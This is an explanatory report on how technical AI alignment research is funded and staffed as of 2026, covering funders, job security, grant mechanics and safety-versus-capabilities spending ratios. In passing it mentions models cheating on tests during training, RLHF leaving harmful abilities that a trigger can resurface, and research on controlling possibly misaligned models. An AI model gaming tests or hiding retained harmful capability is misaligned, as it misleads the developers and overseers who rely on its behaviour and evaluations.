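# Funding and Careers in Technical AI Alignment Research

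## What is a funded career in alignment research, and who pays for it?

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. In the early 2010s, very few people did it for a living. As of late 2026, it is an occupation with training schemes, job boards and salaried posts, funded by AI companies, philanthropic foundations, governments and universities. A researcher has a funded career when somebody has agreed to pay for their time and usually for compute, the processing power that experiments need. Whether such a career can last depends on who is paying, how long the agreement runs, and what the researcher could do if it ended.

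### What counts as alignment research

Most figures on funding and jobs cover technical AI safety, a wider category that includes alignment, testing models for dangerous abilities, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), robustness against attack, and security. Definitions of the category vary. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual catalogue of the field, defines it as technical work "intended to prevent future cognitive systems from having large unintended negative effects" and leaves out deliberate misuse, policy, and general tests of model ability. A foundation that funds those things may still report the money as AI safety spending.

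Capabilities work is research, engineering and computing aimed at making AI systems more capable. The same piece of work can be both capabilities work and safety work, although the two are nominally opposites. The clearest case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) divides into three processes. First, people judge a language model's outputs. Developers then use those judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would rate an output. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher with the reward model.

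The safety argument for RLHF is that if raters consistently reward harmless answers, training makes harmless answers more likely. RLHF can also make a model more useful. A language model that has only been through pretraining, the first stage of learning from a mass of text, behaves erratically and follows instructions badly. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that RLHF for helpfulness makes such a model more usable. The same procedure can therefore yield a safer model and a better product. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls RLHF the foundational alignment technique of the current era and says all the leading AI companies use it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) says it is central to ChatGPT's commercial success.

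Some researchers would not count RLHF as safety work at all. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) argues that RLHF adapts a general model to a particular use, such as following instructions, and does not guarantee safety, which would require removing every unsafe capability the model had learned earlier. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* gives reason to doubt that RLHF does this, because the training makes harmful output less likely but leaves the underlying ability in place, and the right trigger can bring the output back. These objections concern how well RLHF works, and they do not settle whether the engineer who runs it is doing safety work, because classifying the work by its purpose gives a different answer from classifying it by its effect.

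Arb Research estimated that over 500 full-time equivalents (one is one person's full working time) were "in some sense" adjusting models in this general way at AI companies. For unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from models, its estimate was 10 to 50. Including the first group makes the field much larger and dominated by product teams. The same review put dedicated safety teams at under 5% of staff at each of five large companies.

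Companies can also change where the line between safety and other research falls. In July 2026, OpenAI merged its safety and research work under a new vice-president as its head of safety left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Mergers like this make it harder for outsiders to identify a separate safety team and count its staff.

### How the field acquired its employers

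The field began in small institutes funded largely by private donations, including the Future of Humanity Institute, which opened at Oxford in 2005, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, became the main funder in the second half of the 2010s and helped to start university centres such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. DeepMind and OpenAI built safety teams in the same years, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Governments took an interest after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in 2023. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024. A month later, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, less than a year after promising the team a fifth of the compute it had secured by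 then.

### Five kinds of position

| Position | Who pays | Who can end the job |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety team | The AI company, from investors' money and sales | The company's management |
| Nonprofit laboratory | Foundations and individual donors, through grants | The laboratory's directors, and in effect a funder that declines to renew |
| University group | The university for permanent staff; outside grants for most others | The university, within the rules of tenure; for staff on grants, the end of the grant |
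| Government institute | Taxpayers, through a department's budget | The institute, or ministers who change its budget or purpose |
| Independent researcher | A funder, through a personal grant | Nobody dismisses the researcher, but the grant runs out |

Two disputes at OpenAI in 2026 show how much control a company's management has over safety researchers' work. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denied this. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects such as biological risk and cybersecurity. Nobody appears to have lost a job, so the episode is weak evidence of insecure employment, but it does show that a company can change a safety researcher's team and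 responsibilities.

In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives conflicting accounts from the two sides. OpenAI said that an investigation had found breaches of its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. The published accounts do not settle who is right. In both, OpenAI made the accusation, investigated it and decided the outcome.

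A nonprofit laboratory is legally separate from its funders, and its directors do the hiring and firing. Funders exercise their power when they decide whether to renew a grant. When a grant nears its end date, Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* requires a new investigation into whether to fund another round. This investigation can be quicker than the original, but the process does not make renewal automatic.

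Job security varies most among university posts. A tenured professor has about the most secure job in the field, because the university pays the salary and can dismiss the professor only on narrow grounds. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in the same group usually depend on a fixed-term grant from an outside funder. If Coefficient Giving awarded the grant for a specific project, any money left at the end goes back to it unless it approves an extension.

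Government institutes run on budgets that ministers set. The UK's AI Security Institute is the largest with a published forward budget. The science ministry's spending plans, DSIT (2025), allocate it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, but warn that the figures are "a guide" and that the ministry may move money between programmes. UK AISI uses firmer language in its recruiting, where it advertises "long-term resourcing commitments". Revisions so far have increased its budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) added £120 million but did not specify a period.

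American staff had a worse time. In February 2025, a month after a change of president, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that recently hired staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) were bracing for dismissal, and described NIST's AI Safety Institute as "gutted". The cuts that followed in March were narrower. Axios (2025) found that NIST let 73 probationary staff go, 42 of them from the offices handling semiconductor subsidies, and that none were technical staff. The researchers kept their jobs that time, after some weeks of uncertainty.

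An independent researcher has no employer and is funded by a grant made to them personally. Funders also use "independent" more broadly. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced $7.5 million for a fund called The Alignment Project, uses the word for research outside the leading AI companies, so a university or nonprofit employee could qualify.

### From donor to salary

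Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a couple whose fortune comes largely from Facebook, which Moskovitz co-founded, hold their charitable money in their foundation, Good Ventures, or in a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a public charity from which a donor recommends grants. Coefficient Giving decides where the money should go but mostly does not hold it. Tuna chairs the boards of the two entities that employ most of Coefficient Giving's staff, and Moskovitz sits on both, according to its *Our Structure* page. Coefficient Giving also directs money from other donors, which more than doubled in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

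A member of Coefficient Giving's staff finds a promising organisation and investigates it. The investigation typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time, and longer for complex grants. Senior staff then give conditional approval, and Coefficient recommends the grant to whichever foundation or charity legally holds the money. That body makes its own legal checks and pays. Coefficient says over 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have gone through, so nearly all the risk for an applicant comes before that approval. In 2024 the median wait from approval to payment was 22 days for American nonprofits and for individuals, 50 for American universities and 76 for universities abroad, a delay that matters mainly to applicants living on savings.

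The process has since become faster. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that a typical grant now needs active sign-off from one person besides the lead investigator, and that one $10 million grant was approved 12 days after the first conversation.

An organisation spends some of each grant dollar on overheads such as rent and administration. Coefficient Giving caps these at 10% of direct costs for universities and typically at 15% for others, or about 9 cents and 13 cents of each dollar. The rest pays for people and compute. Resolution, a new alignment organisation, plans to spend its grant on researchers, metered use of existing AI models, and chips for small and medium-sized experiments. It will also pass a small part on to researchers elsewhere.

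Regranting of this kind makes double counting easy. OpenAI gave its $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, which was a £30 million fund run by the alignment team of the UK's government institute, according to Resolution's account of its founders' earlier work. Adding up company gifts, government programmes and researchers' grants could count the $7.5 million three times.

### Commitments and payments

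A funder's commitment, the money it has promised, can be much larger than its payments, the money that has arrived. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, announced in 2026, has a headline figure of $160 million, but only $108 million of that is the base grant. Resolution says the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much compute it needs, so some of that money may never arrive if hiring goes slowly.

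Even when a grant has no conditions, the amount committed in a year can differ from the amount spent that year. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. Those commitments total about $138 million, but only about $58 million a year if the two organisations spread the spending evenly. Coefficient's annual totals, including the more than $1 billion it expects for 2026, count sums committed. A steep rise in these totals can therefore partly reflect longer grants, and a fall the following year need not mean layoffs. Longer grants are also more valuable to researchers, because a three-year commitment is more secure than three one-year grants that each need renewing.

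"Committed" has another sense in grant paperwork. Coefficient Giving requires grantees to have "formally committed" their funds by the end date, which means they must have spent the money or signed a contract to spend it.

### Three tests of a sustainable career

A career in alignment research is sustainable to the extent that funding continues, people stay in the field, and a researcher can lose one source of funding without having to leave.

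Whether funding continues depends partly on runway, the time a person or organisation can keep going on money already secured. A laboratory with $10 million in the bank and costs of $5 million a year has a runway of two years. After that, it needs its funding renewed, which depends on the funder's wealth and priorities at the time.

Retention is the share of a defined group still doing alignment or safety work after a stated time. It can be low even when funding is plentiful, if the work is unrewarding or other jobs pay better. Measured retention also depends on how the field is defined. A researcher who moves from a nonprofit to a company team that runs RLHF counts as having stayed under some definitions but not others.

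Losing a funder affects an organisation differently from a person. Resolution started with Coefficient Giving as its sole funder, though it hopes to raise money from others later. FAR.AI, another nonprofit laboratory, secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its principal supporters. Having several funders protects FAR.AI only if no single one supplies most of the money and they would not all have to cut back at once.

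A career can outlast an employer if the person moves to another one. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, worked at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind and was then chief scientist of the UK's government institute. His co-founder Daniel Murfet gave up a tenured post for a small nonprofit, Timaeus, before joining him, according to Resolution. Together they have been paid by four of the five kinds of employer or payer in the table. But both are senior and well known, so their moves are poor evidence that someone two years into the field, living on a first personal grant, could do the same.

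## How much do foundations and governments spend?

Foundations, individual donors and governments pay for most of the positions outside the AI companies. Coefficient Giving, the largest of these funders, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026, it said it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year, about six times its 2024 total. It committed $352 million in August, about as much as in all of 2025.

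Field-building spending brings people into the field or supports them once they are there, for example through training, events and shared offices. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* mentions MATS, a programme that places aspiring safety researchers with mentors and trains more than 100 a year. The totals exclude biosecurity, which had $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million by early September 2026, and they appear to exclude AI policy.

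August is a poor guide to a normal month because a few very large grants can dominate a month's total. Coefficient made most of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks in 2026, and its grant to Resolution alone could reach $160 million. The totals also don't measure how much Coefficient could afford to give. It says staff time is the main limit on its work, and it expects to keep turning down good proposals.

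### Why the figures for Coefficient Giving differ

Other figures for Coefficient range from $28 million to $409 million a year, mainly because they cover different sets of grants.

Coefficient's published 2025 grants from two of its funds total $409 million, according to a tally in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a survey of funders by a platform where donors fund publicly listed projects. The Navigating Transformative AI Fund had 189 grants worth $324.3 million, and the GCR Opportunities Fund, which covers global catastrophic risks more broadly, had 43 worth $85 million.

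This method can include grants that have little to do with AI, and it misses grants that Coefficient has not published. Some grants are clearly missing, because the $324.3 million for the whole AI fund is less than the $351 million that Coefficient says it committed to just three areas of AI work. Published totals also keep changing. In the second half of September 2026, the GCR Opportunities Fund's total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because Coefficient had re-dated or reclassified some grants.

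The database is much further behind for 2026. By the start of November, it listed about $287 million from the two funds, less than a third of what Coefficient expects to commit. It was missing the Resolution grant and a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research. Manifund describes the expected $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks, which would include biosecurity, but Coefficient's own narrower description is more reliable.

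MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page recruiting trainee grantmakers, gives a much lower figure, crediting Coefficient's technical team with "$150M+ in grants in 2025". This excludes separate spending on security and most field-building. If the $351 million uses the same accounting, at least about 43% of it went through the technical team. The $150 million figure is more useful for someone hoping to be paid for research, although the team also helps to found organisations and funds work outside alignment, such as interpretability.

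The $28 million is for 2024, when Coefficient was still called Open Philanthropy. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, posted in October of that year, uses the public list of grants filed under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" and excludes the policy grants. It sorts the rest by research area, in most cases from the name of the grant alone. Evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what models can do, received 68% of the money, mostly through a single call for proposals on benchmarks for language models.

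Coefficient's own figure for 2024 is six times as large, partly because the analysis covered only about ten months and partly because Coefficient's figure includes security work and any field-building that it filed under another heading. Late publication probably explains much of the rest of the gap. Manifund found that in late 2026 Coefficient was still adding back-dated grants, so a list downloaded in October 2024 would have been missing many of that year's grants.

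This weakens the analysis's most striking finding, that technical funding other than evaluations had fallen by more than 80% in two years, from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024. The projection matches ten months of recorded grants scaled up to twelve. Scaling allows for the remaining two months, but not for grants that Open Philanthropy had already made and not yet published. There had been two years to add missing grants to the 2022 records. Funding therefore probably fell by much less than 80%, if it fell at all.

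The finding about evaluations is harder to dismiss. Unpublished grants could have changed the proportions, but a larger total is not evidence that they did. The author worried that few grants went directly to making systems aligned or controllable, and that better measurement would not by itself stop anyone from building a dangerous system.

### Other private funders

Manifund's edition of 1 November 2026 gives figures for thirteen funders. Many of the 2026 figures are forecasts or guesses, so the last column below gives the basis for each.

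| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | $60M | $200M | A target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss grantmaker | $30M | $100M | Its stated maximum for all its causes |
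| Astralis Foundation, which pools money from over a dozen donors | No figure | $100M | A target in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $64M | Recommendations from its main round |
| Lightcone Commons, a platform on which donors share the cost of grants | $0 | $45M | Its forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), for urgent gaps | About $15M | $40M | Private communications |
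| Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact, a training organisation | $0 | $11M | Ten months of grants, extrapolated |
| GTR AI Safety Fund, started by the German investor Jan Beckers | No figure | About $10M | A yearly share of €50M |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Ten months of donations, extrapolated |
| Transformative AI Fund, formerly the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Mainly money left when the old fund closed |

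The columns add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Some money is counted twice. For instance, Coefficient gave BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6 million, and BlueDot now makes its own grants, while AISTOF makes some of its grants through Manifund. But BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund together expect to give $23 million in 2026, so removing all three would lower that year's total by only a little over 1%.

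The forecasts matter far more, and the OpenAI Foundation's is the largest after Coefficient's. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", but by 1 November it had not published a list of them. It uses "resilience" to cover defences against biological and cyber attacks and the effects of AI on young people, as well as the safety of models. The foundation's money could also arguably be left out of a total for non-company funding, since its wealth is largely its stake in OpenAI.

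Estimates of Longview's total giving for 2026 depend heavily on the method used. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated about $350 million by doubling the rise in a running total on Longview's website, which went from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. The November figure of $200 million comes from a target in old hiring materials, so the drop does not necessarily mean that Longview cut its giving.

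Other forecasts proved too low. SFF expected its main 2026 round to distribute between $14 million and $28 million but recommended $63 million across 115 grants. Lightcone Commons planned for $15 million to $25 million when it launched in July. It has since decided the round and now expects about $45 million. For AISTOF, Manifund's own database lists an estimate of $25 million in 2026, well below the $40 million in the table.

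Much of this money will not go to technical researchers. Governance is the only AI programme that Macroscopic names, and Macroscopic's $100 million ceiling also covers causes such as animal welfare. Astralis concentrates on international cooperation and governance. Together the two funders put around $10 million into Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safer. Jaan Tallinn, SFF's founding donor, wants to support liability laws and speed limits on AI as well as technical safeguards.

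### Small grants since August 2026

Independent researchers and new projects depend on grants far smaller than Coefficient's, and the organisations making those grants have changed. The Long-Term Future Fund used to make 100 to 200 grants a year, worth $5 million to $6 million in total. According to Manifund, it made only 20 in 2025, worth $1.2 million, and it closed in August 2026. Its departing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy. Its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $0.9 million of seed money and had published no grants by November.

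BlueDot Impact has more than filled the gap in dollar terms. By 1 November it had given $9.15 million in 1,276 grants, almost all of them in 2026, and in September it took over Coefficient's programme for people changing careers. But most of its grants are too small to live on. The 1,181 "rapid grants" average about $3,000 each. The 95 career transition grants average about $59,000, which could support someone for several months to a year, though some go to people entering biosecurity.

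The GTR fund, which opened in September, also offers grants to individuals at any career stage and in any country. Its €50 million will last three to seven years, or roughly €7 million to €17 million a year.

Other sources have shrunk or stalled. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that gave $7 million in grants in 2025, has paused its doctoral fellowship while it reassesses the programme. The Navigation Fund announced $20 million a year for AI safety but seems never to have provided the money. Three Schmidt Sciences calls for safety proposals closed between May and August. It had promised decisions on two of them by the summer, but by November it had named no winners for any of the three.

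The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the AI Safety Fund at over $10 million, with support from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and private philanthropists. The fund gave out most of that money in 2024 and 2025 and appears to be winding down.

### Governments

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has about $89 million for 2025/26, with £60 million (about $81 million) a year planned after that. An extra £120 million from HM Treasury would raise the yearly figure by half if ministers spread it over four years.

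Only part of that budget pays for alignment research. The institute is best known for testing powerful models before release, and the increase owed more to security concerns than to alignment. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the announcement came amid growing concern about cyber risks, after security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. The same package included £100 million for a biosecurity laboratory.

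The Alignment Project is the clearest case of public money going to alignment itself. UK AISI runs this pooled fund, which opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million. In early 2026, UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced new partners and another £12 million, for a total of £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the increase, which it announced as a $7.5 million gift.

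The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 based on criteria such as relevance and feasibility, then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers assessed the full proposals. Sixty received funding, or about one in thirteen applications. If the whole £27 million went to them, the average award was £450,000. The projects include work on mechanism design by economists at Yale and MIT, and a Stanford project on making model training more predictable.

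The £27 million includes both government and private money. The partners include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, the companies Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and private funders such as Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF. Canada's share is $1 million. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research chose four projects and gave each $165,000 for one year, presumably in Canadian dollars, with a possible second year. At that rate, $1 million would pay for one year of all four projects and a second year of two.

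When UK AISI announced the 60 awards, it said that applications for a second round would open in the summer of 2026. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to run other academic grant schemes. A university group that hired people on a first-round award therefore cannot count on this fund for renewal.

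The US government still funds safety research after the cuts at the National Institute of Standards and Technology in early 2025. Manifund lists AI Forge, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, which pays for university research on interpretability, robustness and the control of AI systems. Its second cycle offers awards of about $1.5 million over one year, with abstracts due by 6 November 2026. Manifund does not give the programme's total budget, but even 20 awards would cost only about $30 million, less than 2% of what private funders expect to give in 2026.

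Manifund lists no European Union programme, but it mentions a company pledge that could matter to British researchers as much as some public schemes. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA promised compute "valued at $250 million" over five years for UK research on the safety and security of AI agents. That averages $50 million a year by NVIDIA's own valuation, and it does not cover salaries.

### The total, and the share for alignment

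Non-company funding for AI safety came to between $600 million and $655 million in 2025. The lower end uses Coefficient's own figure of $351 million, and the upper end uses Manifund's figure of $409 million. Each total also includes $157 million from the table's other funders and $89 million for UK AISI.

As of November, estimates for 2026 range from $1.3 billion to $2.1 billion. The low estimate counts $1 billion from Coefficient, $63 million from SFF and $45 million from Lightcone Commons, and assumes that the other funders give no more than they did in 2025. It includes nothing from the OpenAI Foundation and only the planned £60 million from UK AISI. The high estimate uses every forecast in Manifund's table and adds UK AISI's £60 million and the full extra £120 million. Both estimates depend on Coefficient meeting its own forecast and on the wealth of donors who, Chen (2026) suspects in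 *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, are heavily exposed to AI.

These ranges leave out American and EU programmes, ordinary university budgets, and direct company support, such as the credits of up to $50,000 in Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026). They also leave out the Alignment Project, because some of its partners' money is already in the figures above. Much of the 2026 money consists of multi-year commitments, so spending in 2026 itself will be lower.

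No funder's accounts separate alignment in the narrow sense from the rest of AI safety. The most comprehensive database, Manifund's *Trace*, does not help separate them. *Announcing Trace* introduced it in August 2026 with $2.8 billion of AI safety funding on record, and by November it held $3.5 billion across more than 4,900 grants. AI assigned most of the cause labels, which *Trace* warns may be inaccurate. The database contains estimates where funders do not report their grants. For example, it itemises only 9% of AISTOF's giving.

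The closest available figure for alignment spending in 2025 is the technical team's $150 million or more, which is about a quarter of all non-company funding and includes other work. For 2026, the large grants whose stated purpose is alignment total about $190 million, or 9% to 14% of estimated non-company funding. This counts Resolution's maximum of $160 million and the Alignment Project without OpenAI's gift. Redwood Research studies both alignment and ways of controlling models that may be misaligned. Adding its grant, and $10 million for a new institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety, brings the total to about $270 million, or 13% to 21%. The true share could well be higher, because Coefficient has yet to publish most of its 2026 grants.

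## How does the total compare with spending on AI capabilities?

Foundations and governments committed about $630 million to AI safety in 2025, taking the middle of the estimated range. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development that year, roughly thirty times as much. But AI companies also fund their own safety research, which may cost nearly as much as the work foundations and governments fund. Outsiders can only guess at that amount, so any ratio of safety spending to capabilities spending is partly a guess.

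### Why companies' safety spending is hard to know

American accounting rules require a listed company to report its total research and development expense, but not how much of it went to safety. Few AI companies volunteer that figure.

A company that wanted to publish a figure for its safety spending would first have to decide whose salaries to include. Arb Research lists thirteen safety teams at Anthropic. Some, such as interpretability and alignment stress-testing, clearly belong in the total. Others belong less clearly, such as Trust and Safety, Societal Impacts, and Model Welfare, which studies whether AI systems have interests that matter morally. At Google DeepMind, one of the listed teams handles account bans and trains models to refuse requests. At Meta, much of the safety work is "integrated into" capabilities research, so less of it has a separate budget.

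Staff also split their time between capabilities and alignment. An engineer who builds training exercises for a new model may spend one week improving its coding and the next stopping it from cheating on tests. Anyone comparing spending on the two would have to decide how much of that engineer's salary to count toward each.

Compute is even harder to divide between safety and capabilities, because one training run can teach a model both to write better software and to refuse to help build a weapon. A company could reasonably count only the extra cost of the safety examples, which might be small, or assign safety a share of the whole run's cost, which might be enormous.

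Companies also have reasons to present the number differently to different audiences. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from Anthropic's share prospectus that the company was playing down how much it would give up for safety, to sound like a normal business. With recruits or critics, companies are tempted to make their safety effort sound larger.

### What the companies disclose

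Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering, *Form S-1* (2026), in October 2026. The cover describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, in this case the responsible development of advanced AI. This gives the directors legal room to spend on safety at the expense of profit, but it does not commit them to any amount.

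Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts compute spending in the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion. That is more than half of the company's total operating expenses for the quarter, which Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports as $17.5 billion. The compute total does not separate safety research, such as interpretability experiments, from commercial use, such as customers' coding requests.

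In October, Anthropic also promised 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund. Those shares would be worth $100 billion if the company were worth $2 trillion, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). They should not be counted in a total for safety, because Anthropic says the fund is for other kinds of giving and its safety and interpretability research will continue inside the company. Olson gives a figure of $200 million for Anthropic's work on AI and the labour market, but none for its safety research.

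OpenAI is privately held, and its figures come from a leak. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained the company's audited accounts and reported on them in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). The Financial Times then verified the accounts. A Chinese summary of its report, 金融界's *IPO前“烧钱”不停，曝OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026), puts 2025 spending at about $19 billion on research and development and nearly $6 billion on sales and marketing. Neither figure shows safety spending separately.

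Google DeepMind reported spending of £1.3 billion for 2024, but Arb Research points out that this figure excludes most of the laboratory's running costs, including the compute for Google's Gemini models. Dividing a safety budget by that figure would make the share spent on safety look far too large.

Outside assessments do not supply the missing spending figures. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, for example, grades companies on matters such as how they assess risks and what safety plans they have published. The grades are useful to somebody choosing an employer, but they can't be used to calculate what a company spends on safety.

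### How outsiders estimate it

The usual method for estimating a company's safety spending multiplies the number of safety staff by the cost of employing each one. It then multiplies the company's total compute bill by the share that goes to safety work.

Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023) is the best-known early attempt to estimate what the leading companies spend on safety. McAleese multiplied an estimate of how many people worked on safety at those companies by a cost per person, and got a total of about $32 million a year. People still quote the figure, although it is far out of date. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, according to You's figures. In the third quarter of 2026, it was spending $32 million about every seven hours.

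Staff numbers have also changed, and Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Arb Research put Anthropic's safety team at under 5% of staff in 2025. If that still holds, the team has at most about 250 people. Arb's limit for OpenAI was 3%, which allows for another 150 people, assuming OpenAI also has about 5,000 staff. At an assumed $1 million a year each, including share awards, 400 people would cost $400 million. This is more than twelve times McAleese's estimate for all the companies, even though it covers only two of them and excludes compute.

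Uncertainty about the share of compute that goes to safety work affects the estimate more than any likely error in the staff count. OpenAI and Anthropic together may spend around $86 billion on research and compute in 2026 (worked out below). If safety work gets 1% of that, the companies' total safety spending is about $1.3 billion, compared with about $0.5 billion at 0.1% and $4.7 billion at 5%. The 5% case assumes that safety researchers get about as much compute per person as everyone else at Anthropic, which is possible, and it is well below the fifth that OpenAI once promised its Superalignment team. No public evidence shows which share is closest to the truth.

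### Working out the ratio

Calculating a ratio also requires a figure for capabilities spending. The usual choice is either the research and development expense of the companies that build the most advanced models or the large technology companies' capital spending on data centres, chips and other long-lasting assets.

The table below depends on these figures and assumptions:

- **OpenAI's research and development:** $19 billion in 2025. The 2026 figure of $57 billion assumes that it tripled, which is the yearly growth rate You gives for OpenAI's compute spending.
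- **Anthropic's compute and infrastructure,** as a stand-in for research and development: about $7.5 billion in 2025 and $29 billion in 2026. The first figure fills in one missing quarter, and the second assumes that the last quarter of 2026 costs the same as the third.
- **Capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta:** roughly $400 billion in 2025, and about $650 billion in 2026 on the plans they gave early in the year.
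- **OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety spending:** 400 staff in 2026 and half as many in 2025, at $1 million each, plus 1% of the two companies' combined research and compute figure.

The amounts for philanthropy and government are the middle of each year's range.

| Safety money counted | Year | Amount | As a share of OpenAI and Anthropic's research and compute | As a share of big technology companies' capital spending |
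|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | 2025 | $0.54B | 2.0% | 0.14% |
| Philanthropy | 2026 | $1.5B | 1.7% | 0.23% |
| Philanthropy and government | 2025 | $0.63B | 2.4% | 0.16% |
| Philanthropy and government | 2026 | $1.7B | 2.0% | 0.26% |
| Philanthropy, government and the two companies | 2025 | $1.1B | 4.2% | 0.28% |
| Philanthropy, government and the two companies | 2026 | $3.0B | 3.5% | 0.46% |

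The highest percentage in the table is thirty times the lowest, though both describe 2025 and are consistent with the same underlying facts. A narrower definition of safety widens the gap. Coefficient Giving's technical team granted about $150 million in 2025, which was about 0.04% of capital spending and less than a hundredth of the 4.2% in the table.

The table does not show conclusively whether safety funding is growing faster or slower than spending on capabilities. Philanthropic safety funding nearly tripled between 2025 and 2026 but fell as a share of the two companies' spending on research and compute. The fall depends on the assumption that OpenAI's research budget tripled. If it only doubled, the share would have risen slightly, from 2.0% to 2.2%. As a share of capital spending, philanthropic funding rose in every row.

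Both measures of capabilities spending are flawed. Anthropic's compute bill overstates it by including the cost of running models for paying customers, which does not make the models more capable. Leaving out the pay of Anthropic's researchers has the opposite effect. The research figure omits Google, Meta and xAI. Google and Meta do not report AI research separately from their other research. Including all three companies would lower every percentage in that column.

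Capital spending has a different problem, because the company that buys the chips is often not the one that uses them. Anthropic's own capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026 (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*), because it rents most of its capacity from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Those companies' capital spending already covers many of the chips Anthropic pays to use, so adding it to Anthropic's compute bill would count those chips twice. Amazon's capital spending also covers warehouses and cloud services unrelated to AI. Anthropic has begun to buy some of its own chips, so its capital spending will probably rise sharply even if it uses no more compute than it would have rented.

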